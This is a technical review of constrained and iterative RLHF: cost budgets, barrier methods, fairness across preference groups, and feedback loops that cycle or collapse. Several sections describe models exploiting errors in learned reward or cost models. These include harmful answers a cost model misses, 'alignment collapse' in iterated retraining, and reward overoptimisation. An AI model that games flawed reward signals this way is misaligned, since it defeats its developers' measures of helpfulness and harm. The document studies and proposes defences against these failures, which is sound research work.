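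The experiments used Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant with 7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, with new answers and labels each time, and from the second round they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model to be both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also report that their method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did.

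These results are encouraging for a small model from 2023, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods. One requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average.

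### Why a learned limit can fail

A cost model learns from human judgments in the same way as a reward model, so it can make the same mistakes. Training then favours harmful answers that the cost model fails to recognise.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers are harmful, harmful answers score 3 higher on reward, and the cost model catches 99 per cent of them. Developers allow at most 1 per cent of answers to be harmful according to the cost model. At τ = 1, the best policy meets this limit, but 18 per cent of its answers are actually harmful. At τ = 0.5, 80 per cent are. The penalty λ applies only to the harmful answers that the cost model catches, so the others keep their full advantage in reward.

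When annotators disagree about harm, an answer that seriously harms a few people may get a lower harm score than one that mildly annoys most people.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the cost scale. Adding 0.5 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged but make a budget of 0.25 impossible to meet. Latham and Moharrami point out that developers can avoid this problem by measuring improvement relative to the reference model. That is a different requirement, though, because a model that improves on a very harmful reference model may still be harmful.

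*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) lists several of these weaknesses, including that the reward and cost models can both be wrong and may work poorly on new kinds of answers. It proposes training without either model.

### What primal-dual training converges to

Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy and updating λ. In Liu, Kline and Wei's version, evaluators compare pairs of conversations on helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether individual conversations are acceptable. The algorithm estimates value directly from the share of evaluators who give each answer.

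They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit both shrink at least as fast as

1/√T + √(log M / M) + γ^H/(1 − γ),

ignoring constants. T is the number of training rounds, M is the number of evaluators for each question, H is the length at which developers cut off conversations, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The proof assumes that developers know exactly how differences in value translate into choices, that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, and that the policy can set its probabilities separately in every situation.

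The evaluator term shrinks so slowly that reducing it to 0.01 would take about 117,000 evaluators per question. The algorithm also has to ask about every action in every situation, which is feasible in Liu, Kline and Wei's simulation, with ten situations and four actions, but not in a chatbot. In that simulation, increasing the evaluators from 64 to 256 made almost no difference. A second algorithm avoids asking about every action by testing small random changes to the policy. Its training error shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

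Both guarantees apply to the average over all training rounds. With a budget of 0.25, a run whose policies alternated between average costs of 0.45 and 0.05 would meet the limit on average, even though half of its policies exceeded it.

### Staying within the limit during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to meet the limit, including policies that the algorithm tries only to gather feedback. They add a barrier to the objective:

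η log(b − average cost).

The term in brackets is the safety margin. As it approaches zero, the barrier falls without limit and pushes the policy back. The constant η sets the barrier's strength. The method also estimates the margin cautiously and restricts each update so that the policy loses at most half its margin.

The final policy stays slightly inside the limit. In the colour example with τ = 1, a budget of 0.25 and η = 0.01, it would name red 24.2 per cent of the time.

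Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy breaks the limit during training and the final policy is close to the best one allowed. The guarantee requires that training start from a policy that already meets the limit and that some change to the policy can always move it away from the boundary. They compared their method with Liu, Kline and Wei's second algorithm in a small simulation with three limits and on Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model.

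| Test | Primal-dual policies over the limit | Worst primal-dual margin | Barrier policies over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, little noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% |
| Simulation, more noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% |

In the language model test, the barrier method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. The primal-dual policies that met the limit averaged 2.86, so developers who care only about the released model could pick one of those and get a more helpful model. The barrier method is more useful when training itself can cause harm, for example when real users see the answers.

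The language model experiment adjusted only eight parameters and used simulated evaluators based on the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Even so, the stated settings imply about 157 million simulated judgments per run. In theory, halving the error takes up to 256 times as many judgments when the required accuracy is already high. Chen, Huang and colleagues limit only each policy's average cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still give some harmful answers.

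### Length budgets

Length is easier to limit than harm because a program can count tokens exactly. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve mathematics problems while keeping the average answer within a budget of B tokens. The weight λ on the length penalty rises when the average answer in the current batch is over budget and falls when it is under.

Charging for every token caused trouble. Whenever λ was above zero, a shorter answer always scored higher than an equally correct longer one, and early in training the model's answers collapsed into very short, useless text. LACONIC therefore charges only for tokens beyond the budget:

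cost = max{ (length − B)/B, 0 }.

It also caps λ so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

Under idealised conditions, the method converges to a policy that meets the budget. For answers that are either right or wrong, its accuracy is at most B/L_max below the best possible, where B is the budget and L_max is the longest answer allowed. The experiments used a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, so the guarantee allows a loss of 50 percentage points and is nearly useless in practice. The measured losses were much smaller. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

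| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

LACONIC halved the length of answers with little loss of accuracy, but the average was still above the budget in both rows. The models had stayed near their budgets in training, where no answer could exceed about 4,000 tokens. The tests allowed 32,000 and included harder problems. The same can happen with a limit on harm, because average harm may be acceptable on the training prompts but higher on the prompts users write.

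### Limits compared with weighted sums

Developers could also choose a fixed λ and maximise r − λc without setting a budget. With a positive KL penalty, this can produce the same policy as a budget. In the colour example, setting λ to 1.15 gives 25 per cent red, 58 per cent blue and 17 per cent green, as does a budget of 0.25.

A fixed penalty on harm and a fixed limit on harm give different results when the reward model changes. Suppose a new reward model doubles the reward gaps between the colours. With the penalty fixed at 1.15, the share of red rises to 35 per cent. With a fixed limit, red stays at 25 per cent and the penalty rises to 1.63. A limit is the better choice when developers know how much harm is acceptable, and a fixed penalty is better when they know how much reward they would give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

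A limit on harm also doesn't reward further reductions once the policy meets it. If the limit on red were 0.6, λ would be zero and the policy would still name red 51 per cent of the time. A weighted sum with a positive penalty on red would always make the policy name red somewhat less often.

Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum may not single out a policy that mixes two answers. In the colour example, the best policy always answers red if λ is below 0.305 and always answers blue if λ is above it. At exactly 0.305, every mixture of the two is equally good. A budget of 0.25 singles out the mixture with 25 per cent red. A small change in λ can cause a large change in the policy, which helps explain why primal-dual training can swing back and forth across a limit.

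A limit on cost can select a plan that no weighted sum of reward and cost would select. Suppose an agent must commit to one of three plans, with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1.1 and costs of 0, 0.4 and 1. If cost is limited to 0.5, the agent chooses the second plan, which has the highest reward within the limit. If the agent instead maximizes reward minus λ times cost, the second plan beats the first only when λ is below 1, and beats the third only when λ is above about 1.17. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the second plan.

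A fixed penalty can have the same effect as a budget if it applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget. In the colour example at τ = 1, any such penalty above 1.15 per unit gives the same policy as the budget. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes a fixed penalty in place of a constantly adjusted λ.

### A minimum for one group

A limit can also guarantee a group of people a minimum average utility. Latham and Moharrami study developers who maximise a target population's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a set minimum. Both groups judge the same pairs of answers, and developers fit a separate reward to each group's choices. The best policy has the same form as before, with the protected group's reward multiplied by λ and added to the target population's.

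Suppose the trio (Carla, Dario and Eve) are the target population and the pair (Ana and Bob) are the protected group. As before, the pair value red at 1 and blue at 0, and the trio value red at 0.1 and blue at 1. Without a KL penalty, a floor of 0.3 for the pair gives 30 per cent red and 70 per cent blue, so the trio's average is 0.73. Raising the floor by another 0.1 would lower the trio's average by 0.09.

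Latham and Moharrami prove a bound on how far a policy trained on a limited number of comparisons can fall below the floor. They assume that each group follows the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The bound becomes very loose when preferences are strong, because it is hard to estimate the difference in reward between two responses when nearly everyone chooses the same one. If the largest allowed reward rises from 1 to 5, the main error term grows about 2,300-fold. The floor applies only on average across prompts, so the protected group could still fare badly on the questions that matter most to it.

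### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result, which proves that a policy trained on a single reward differs from the best policy for a given group by at least a minimum amount. That amount is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences. In one of their tests, most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive text but ignored length.

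The name overstates the result, because no single policy could close the gap for every group. The formula for the best penalised policy implies that a group's loss from a policy π is exactly τ KL(π ‖ π_u), where π_u is the best policy for that group. This loss is zero only if π equals π_u, so one policy cannot be ideal for two groups whose best policies differ. The max-min policy has the same limitation but distributes the losses differently among groups.

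With the same utilities and no KL penalty, max-min gives 53 per cent red and 47 per cent blue, and both groups get an average utility of 0.53. The result depends on the groups' utilities but not their sizes, so it would be the same if the pair were two people in a thousand.

Max-min can also take a lot from one group to give very little to another. Suppose the trio only slightly prefer blue, valuing it at 0.6 and red at 0.5. If the model always answers red, the pair average 1 and the trio 0.5. Under max-min, the model answers red 55 per cent of the time and blue 45 per cent, which gives both groups an average of 0.545. The trio gain less than 0.05 each, and the pair lose more than 0.45 each.

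The method also needs a way to compare utilities between groups. Adding 10 to all of the trio's rewards would leave the trio's choices unchanged, but the pair would then always count as worst off and the model would always answer red. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons by alternating between sorting people into groups and refitting each group's reward. One anonymous comparison per person may not be enough to infer the groups this way.

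### Different policies for different groups

If developers know which group a user belongs to, they can use more than one policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* extends Nash learning to this case. The table compares the options when the trio strongly prefer blue and there is no KL penalty.

| Policy | Answers | Pair's average | Trio's average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
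| RLHF | Always red | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Highest overall average | Always blue | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Floor of 0.3 for the pair | 30% red, 70% blue | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Max-min | 53% red, 47% blue | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Groupwise learning | Red for the pair, blue for the trio | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training a separate policy for each group is simple if every user belongs to only one group. But someone can be both over 60 and a coffee expert, and 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations. The groupwise method keeps a policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. It adjusts the policies and weights after each comparison and needs only one comparison per user.

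With enough data, every group gets at least 1/D of the average utility that its own best single policy would provide, where D is the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for a whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, their average utility is guaranteed to approach the best possible. Smaller groups need more data. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users takes roughly 100 times as many sampled users as reaching it for the whole population.

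The groupwise method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did better with a random choice than with ordinary Nash learning. In a second test, a language model played different people and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for the groupwise method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

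The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so a company with less informative groups might see a smaller benefit. Group-specific answers also don't help when a single decision affects everyone, such as which rule a shared forum should adopt. In such cases, developers still have to choose between a floor, max-min and the highest overall average.

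## What happens when a model's own outputs supply the next round of feedback?

Developers often repeat preference training on the improved model's own answers. The model then affects which responses people compare and, in some pipelines, the reference model that limits how far the next round of training can change it. This loop can settle, cycle forever or narrow to a single answer, and it can correct or entrench errors in the reward.

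### A loop with two settings

Chen and colleagues, whose results on sampling cover one round of IPO, also analyse what happens when developers repeat it. Their loop has two main settings. The first, α, is how far the reference model follows the current model. At α = 0 the original reference model stays in place, and at α = 1 the current model replaces it every round. The second, λ (no longer the price of a limit), is the share of compared responses that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed distribution μ₀. In round t,

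μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ₀,

π_(t+1),i ∝ π_t,i^α π_ref,i^(1−α) exp( Σ_j μ_t,j P_ij / τ ).

At a fixed point, π_(t+1) and π_t are the same policy, π*. Collecting the powers of π* gives, for α below 1,

π*_i ∝ π_ref,i exp( Σ_j μ*_j P_ij / (τ(1 − α)) ).

This is a one-round IPO policy with a penalty weight of τ(1 − α) instead of τ. If the reference model follows the current model halfway, the penalty is effectively half as strong. When λ = 1, this is also the equation for the Nash learning equilibrium, again with the weaker penalty.

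The table shows where the loop ends for the five people when τ = 0.1, λ = 1 and the reference model starts out naming each colour a third of the time.

| α | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 83% | 3% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

After the first round, the policy names red 65 per cent of the time. But it nearly stops naming green, so later comparisons are mostly between red and blue, and blue wins those.

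### When majorities go in circles

A loop can have a fixed point and never reach it. Suppose red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each 80 per cent of the time. With a uniform reference model and uniform μ₀, the even policy, which names each colour a third of the time, is a fixed point at every setting. Write the win rate as 1/2 + a. Chen and colleagues prove that the even policy is unstable if

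α² + (aλ/τ)²/3 > 1.

The left-hand side is the square of the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied in each round. If the policy names red slightly too often, the reference model carries a fraction α of that excess into the next round, and the comparisons push the policy towards blue, which beats red. The deviation therefore moves round the cycle and grows if the two effects together are strong enough.

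Here a = 0.3. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the condition becomes 0.25 + 0.03/τ² > 1, which holds for τ below 0.2. The table shows a run with τ = 0.1 that starts with a moderate preference for red.

| Round | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 3 | 2% | 84% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 91% | 5% | 3% |
| 6 | 29% | under 1% | 71% |

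A user would see the model's favourite colour change every round or two, although people's preferences stay the same throughout.

A second theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any win rates, if

α + λN/(2τ) < 1.

N measures how far the win rates are from one half. It is the spectral norm of the matrix with entries P_ij − 1/2, meaning the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For this cycle, N is 0.3√3, or about 0.52, so convergence is guaranteed when τ is above that value.

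The two theorems leave the range of τ from 0.2 to 0.52 open. Small deviations from the even policy die out in this range, but a run that starts far from it might keep cycling. At τ = 0.25, a run that starts at 98 per cent red spirals in to the even policy, but this doesn't prove that other runs would.

The guarantee is much less useful when there are many responses, because N can be as large as about a third of the number of responses. For 1,000 responses with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the worst case requires τ to be about 320. With a penalty that strong, even unanimous preferences could change the odds between two responses by at most about 0.6 per cent.

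Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α, a smaller λ or a stronger penalty. Another option, suggested by the fixed-point formula, is to take smaller steps towards the same endpoint. The settings α = 0.5 with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.95 with τ = 1 both give an effective penalty of 0.05, but small deviations from the even policy grow by 80 per cent a round under the first and shrink by 3 per cent a round under the second. The reference model can therefore follow the policy closely without causing instability if each round changes the policy only slightly. At α = 1, however, the even policy is unstable at every τ.

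### How steady majorities lead to collapse

Without cycles, the danger is that the loop counts the same majority again and again. Suppose there are only two answers and people prefer the first 60 per cent of the time. The Borda scores then differ by 0.1 under any sampling distribution. With a uniform reference model, each round changes the log-odds of the popular answer to

α × (current log-odds) + 0.1/τ.

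For α below 1, the log-odds approach 0.1/(τ(1 − α)). The table gives the result at τ = 0.1.

| α | Long-run share of the popular answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% |

At α = 1, each round adds 1 to the log-odds, so the popular answer's probability reaches 99.3 per cent after five rounds, even though the people comparing answers still prefer it only 60 per cent of the time. Each new reference model already includes the effect of their earlier comparisons, and the next round adds that effect again.

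Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences, in which majorities never shrink as responses get further apart in the ranking. If each response also does strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one opponent, α = 1 drives all the probability onto the top response. With α below 1, the other responses keep some probability, but their share approaches zero as τ(1 − α) does.

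They find the same behaviours in DPO. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO with α = 1 adds (r_i − r_j)/τ to the log-odds in every round, so ten rounds at τ = 1 produce the same policy as one round at τ = 0.1. A penalty that is strict in each round can therefore be very weak over the whole process.

The paper's conclusion that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent long-run concentration seems too strong. The reason given is that repeated rounds dilute the reference model's influence. That is right at α = 1, but for α below 1 the original reference model keeps its full weight in the fixed-point formula. In the two-answer example with α = 0.5, a reference model that favoured the less popular answer by 7.4 to 1 would produce an even split.

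They also list a larger λ among the causes of collapse, and their bound includes it as a factor. But λ has no effect in the two-answer example, and with α = 1 the policy collapses just as quickly even if none of the comparisons come from the current model. With more than two answers, λ matters because it changes which answers people compare, which can determine where the policy collapses.

The five people's preferences are not strongly transitive, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the loop still collapses at α = 1. The table uses τ = 1, λ = 1 and a uniform start.

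| Round | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 3 | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| 6 | 46.4% | 46.2% | 7% |
| 7 | 46% | 49% | 6% |
| 20 | 22% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 54 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

Red leads for six rounds, until green has become rare enough for the majority's preference for blue to take over. Developers who stopped after three rounds would conclude that the process favours red.

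If a fraction 1 − λ of every sample came from a fixed uniform distribution, green would never disappear from the comparisons. Its share of the sample would fall towards (1 − λ)/3. Red gains on blue whenever green makes up more than 20 per cent of the sample, so red would take all the probability if λ were below 0.4, and blue would if λ were above 0.4.

### The test on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues tested the loop on tables of win rates built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of 35,331 responses, each scored separately on several qualities. They took four responses for each prompt. For each pair, they picked one quality at random and set the win rate to σ(s_i − s_j), where s is the score on that quality. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences, and ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each.

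As α or λ/τ increased, the policies varied more from round to round on the tables with cycles, although the amount differed greatly between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, the same increases brought the final policy's entropy close to zero. Both results agree with the theory.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how often real preferences form cycles. If every pair were compared on the same criterion, the formula for the win rates would be the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot produce a cycle, so all 118 cycles depend on the random switch of criterion between pairs. For example, the first response might beat the second on accuracy, the second beat the third on clarity, and the third beat the first on detail. Real annotators may switch criteria this way, but the experiment assumes that they do. It also applies the formula directly to the win rates, so it doesn't test whether a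 language model in training would follow the same path.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Every round of the IPO loop uses the true win rates, but in iterative RLHF, developers retrain a reward model on the current policy's answers, and that model can be wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game, in which the policy leads by producing answers and the reward model follows by fitting the feedback on them.

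Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the average learned reward minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) the parameters that retraining produces from the answers of policy θ. The score after retraining is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and by the chain rule

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *parameter-steering* term, captures how a change in the policy's answers changes the next reward model, and how that changes the policy's score. PPO and similar algorithms leave out the second term.

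An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A short answer has length 1 and is worth 1 to people, while a long answer has length 3 and is worth 0.5. The reward model can only score an answer as φ times its length, which is too simple to match both values. Retraining sets φ to minimize the squared error on the policy's current answers.

| The policy writes | Fitted φ | Score of a short answer | Score of a long answer |
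|---|---|---|---|
| Only short answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only long answers | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Under ordinary training, the policy switches to long answers in the first row and keeps writing them in the second. Retraining lowers the long answer's score from 3 to its true value of 0.5, but it also lowers the short answer's score to 0.17. The policy no longer writes short answers, so no new feedback corrects that score. Gauthier and colleagues call the general problem *alignment collapse*, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model and the resulting data reinforce them.

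A policy that took retraining into account would choose short answers, because its score after retraining would be 1 with short answers and 0.5 with long ones.

Looking ahead is safest when the policy's average score under the retrained reward model matches its true average utility, because maximising one then maximises the other. This holds for a least-squares model with a free constant and no other restriction on its parameters, since its errors on the training answers average zero. It may not hold for other reward models. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the next reward model towards higher scores for the policy, and new errors in that model could also produce higher scores.

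### Training the policy to look ahead

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to each answer's reward. Calculating the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every reward model parameter. This is impractical for a large network, so they propose two approximations.

The *relaxed* version penalizes or rewards an answer based on how training on it would change its score. If the reward model currently overrates the answer, honest feedback would lower the score, so the answer receives a penalty. An underrated answer receives a bonus. This version requires access to the true preferences. The *lookahead* version avoids that requirement by comparing two successive reward models. It penalizes an answer whose score has just fallen, on the assumption that the earlier model overrated it.

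In a simulation with a known utility function and a small neural network as the reward model, standard training first approached the best policy and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO reached it. In further tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. Standard training often did much better with larger reward models, without any correction.

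The language model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, for 500 steps. A frozen Llama-3.2-1B replaced human annotators. At each step, the policy wrote eight candidate answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the FPO correction. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

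| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO and standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO and standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO and lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's advantage is hard to interpret because that version used the simulated annotator's judgments when choosing among the eight candidates, and standard training did not. Some or all of the gain may come from this extra information. A fairer comparison would give standard training the same number of additional judgments.

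The lookahead version had no such advantage, and its effect was small. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, or about 0.06 two-sided. The win rates compare the finished policies only with one another, so they do not show that standard training made the model worse over time. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say their theory assumes retraining has a single best outcome, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

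### Retraining on the outputs people pick

A similar loop can arise without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones they chose to enlarge. A later model trained on such data learns from its predecessors' most popular outputs.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the case where the model writes K outputs, a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains only on the picks. As K becomes very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds,

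π_t,i ∝ π_0,i exp(t r_i).

This is the RLHF policy with a penalty weight of 1/t, although the training process is never given a reward or a rejected output. If people picked colours according to the rewards fitted to the five people, one round from a uniform start would give 51 per cent red, and ten rounds would give 95.5 per cent.

For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The process can therefore stop only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

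Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend this to people who disagree. They model each output's appeal as a shared reward plus a random deviation. If the deviations follow the same distribution for every output, the process still converges to the outputs with the highest shared reward.

With very large K, the deviations can follow different distributions across outputs, and the process then maximises the average of exp(r + deviation). This favours outputs that divide opinion. An output with reward 0 and normally distributed deviations with a standard deviation of 2 would displace one with a reward of 1.9 that appeals equally to everyone. This happens because people often find a candidate they love among many divisive ones.

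This is a narrow kind of disagreement because the deviations are independent for each candidate, whereas Ana and Bob prefer red every time. If a random member of the five picks their favourite from K answers in each round, the loop converges to the following shares.

| Answers to pick from | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 32% | 68% |
| Very many | 40% | 60% |

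With three or more answers to choose from, red survives because Ana and Bob pick it whenever it appears. If red becomes rare, a red answer will very likely be the only red one in its set, so they pick it more often than its share of the set would predict. The prediction that variety disappears therefore depends on assuming that people share one underlying reward.

### Mixing in reference data

Training only on people's picks is also very sensitive to errors. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.99, the model eventually gives all the probability to the first, but if an error lowered the first reward by 0.02, all the probability would go to the second. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when some outputs are nearly as good as the best, errors this small can make training converge to a completely different set of outputs.

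Adding data from a fixed source in every round reduces the sensitivity. Let m be the share of training data from that source. If m is above (K − 1)/K, the loop has one fixed point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most K(1 − m). The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of outputs. With K = 2 and m = 0.75, an error of at most 0.02 in the rewards cannot shift the policy by more than half a percentage point.

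The requirement is demanding. With four candidates per choice, more than 75 per cent of the data must be reference data. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the threshold. In the limit of very large K, any positive m is enough if the original model gives the best outputs some probability and no output's appeal is vanishingly small. With the fitted colour rewards and 20 per cent uniform data, the loop settles at 72 per cent red, 20 per cent blue and 8 per cent green. Without the uniform data, it would end at 100 per cent red.

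### Less overoptimisation over four rounds

New comparisons can also correct a reward model, because they cover the answers that the policy now gives. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured this over four rounds, collecting new comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million.

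In the first round, true reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In later rounds, true reward stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between it and the learned reward narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Results were best when the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. By the last round, this was four times as much data as in the first, which would help even if the data were not new. But reward models trained on only the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the first-round model, so comparing the policy's current answers seems to help in itself. Averaging the scores or parameters of successive small reward models was no better than using the latest one, but at 160 million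 parameters, combining the scores of several models did almost as well as training on all the data.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy, it could not recover from overoptimisation in the second round, and average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since a policy that has almost stopped giving an answer can rarely learn that the answer is good. Starting from a blend of earlier policies improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

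### Why the outcomes differ

In these experiments, restarting each round from the original model corresponds roughly to α = 0 in the IPO theory, where the full penalty for distance from that model applies in every round. Continuing from the last policy and penalizing only further changes corresponds to α = 1, where small changes accumulate without limit.

The contrast between Wolf and colleagues' improving reward models and Gauthier and colleagues' collapse probably comes from what the reward model can represent and which answers its data cover. In the example with short and long answers, pooling old and new data would not be enough, because with equal numbers of each, φ would be 0.25 and the long answer would still score higher. With a free constant, the reward model could score both answers correctly, but only if the data still included short ones. Wolf and colleagues pooled their data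 and retrained the whole reward model each round. In the experiments that favoured FPO, the small simulation kept only the 50 most recent examples, and the language model pipeline adjusted only the reward model's final layer.

The studies also use different standards of success. Ferbach and colleagues count a rising reward as an improvement because they assume people's picks follow the true reward. Wolf and colleagues measure quality with a single scoring model, which acts like one consistent annotator, so their experiment has no minority whose preferences could disappear. A loop can therefore correct errors in the reward and still eliminate answers that many people prefer. Restarting from the original model each round doesn't prevent this if the penalty is weak. With α = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the loop uses the five people's exact win rates in every round, and the model still ends up naming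 blue more than 99.9 per cent of the time.
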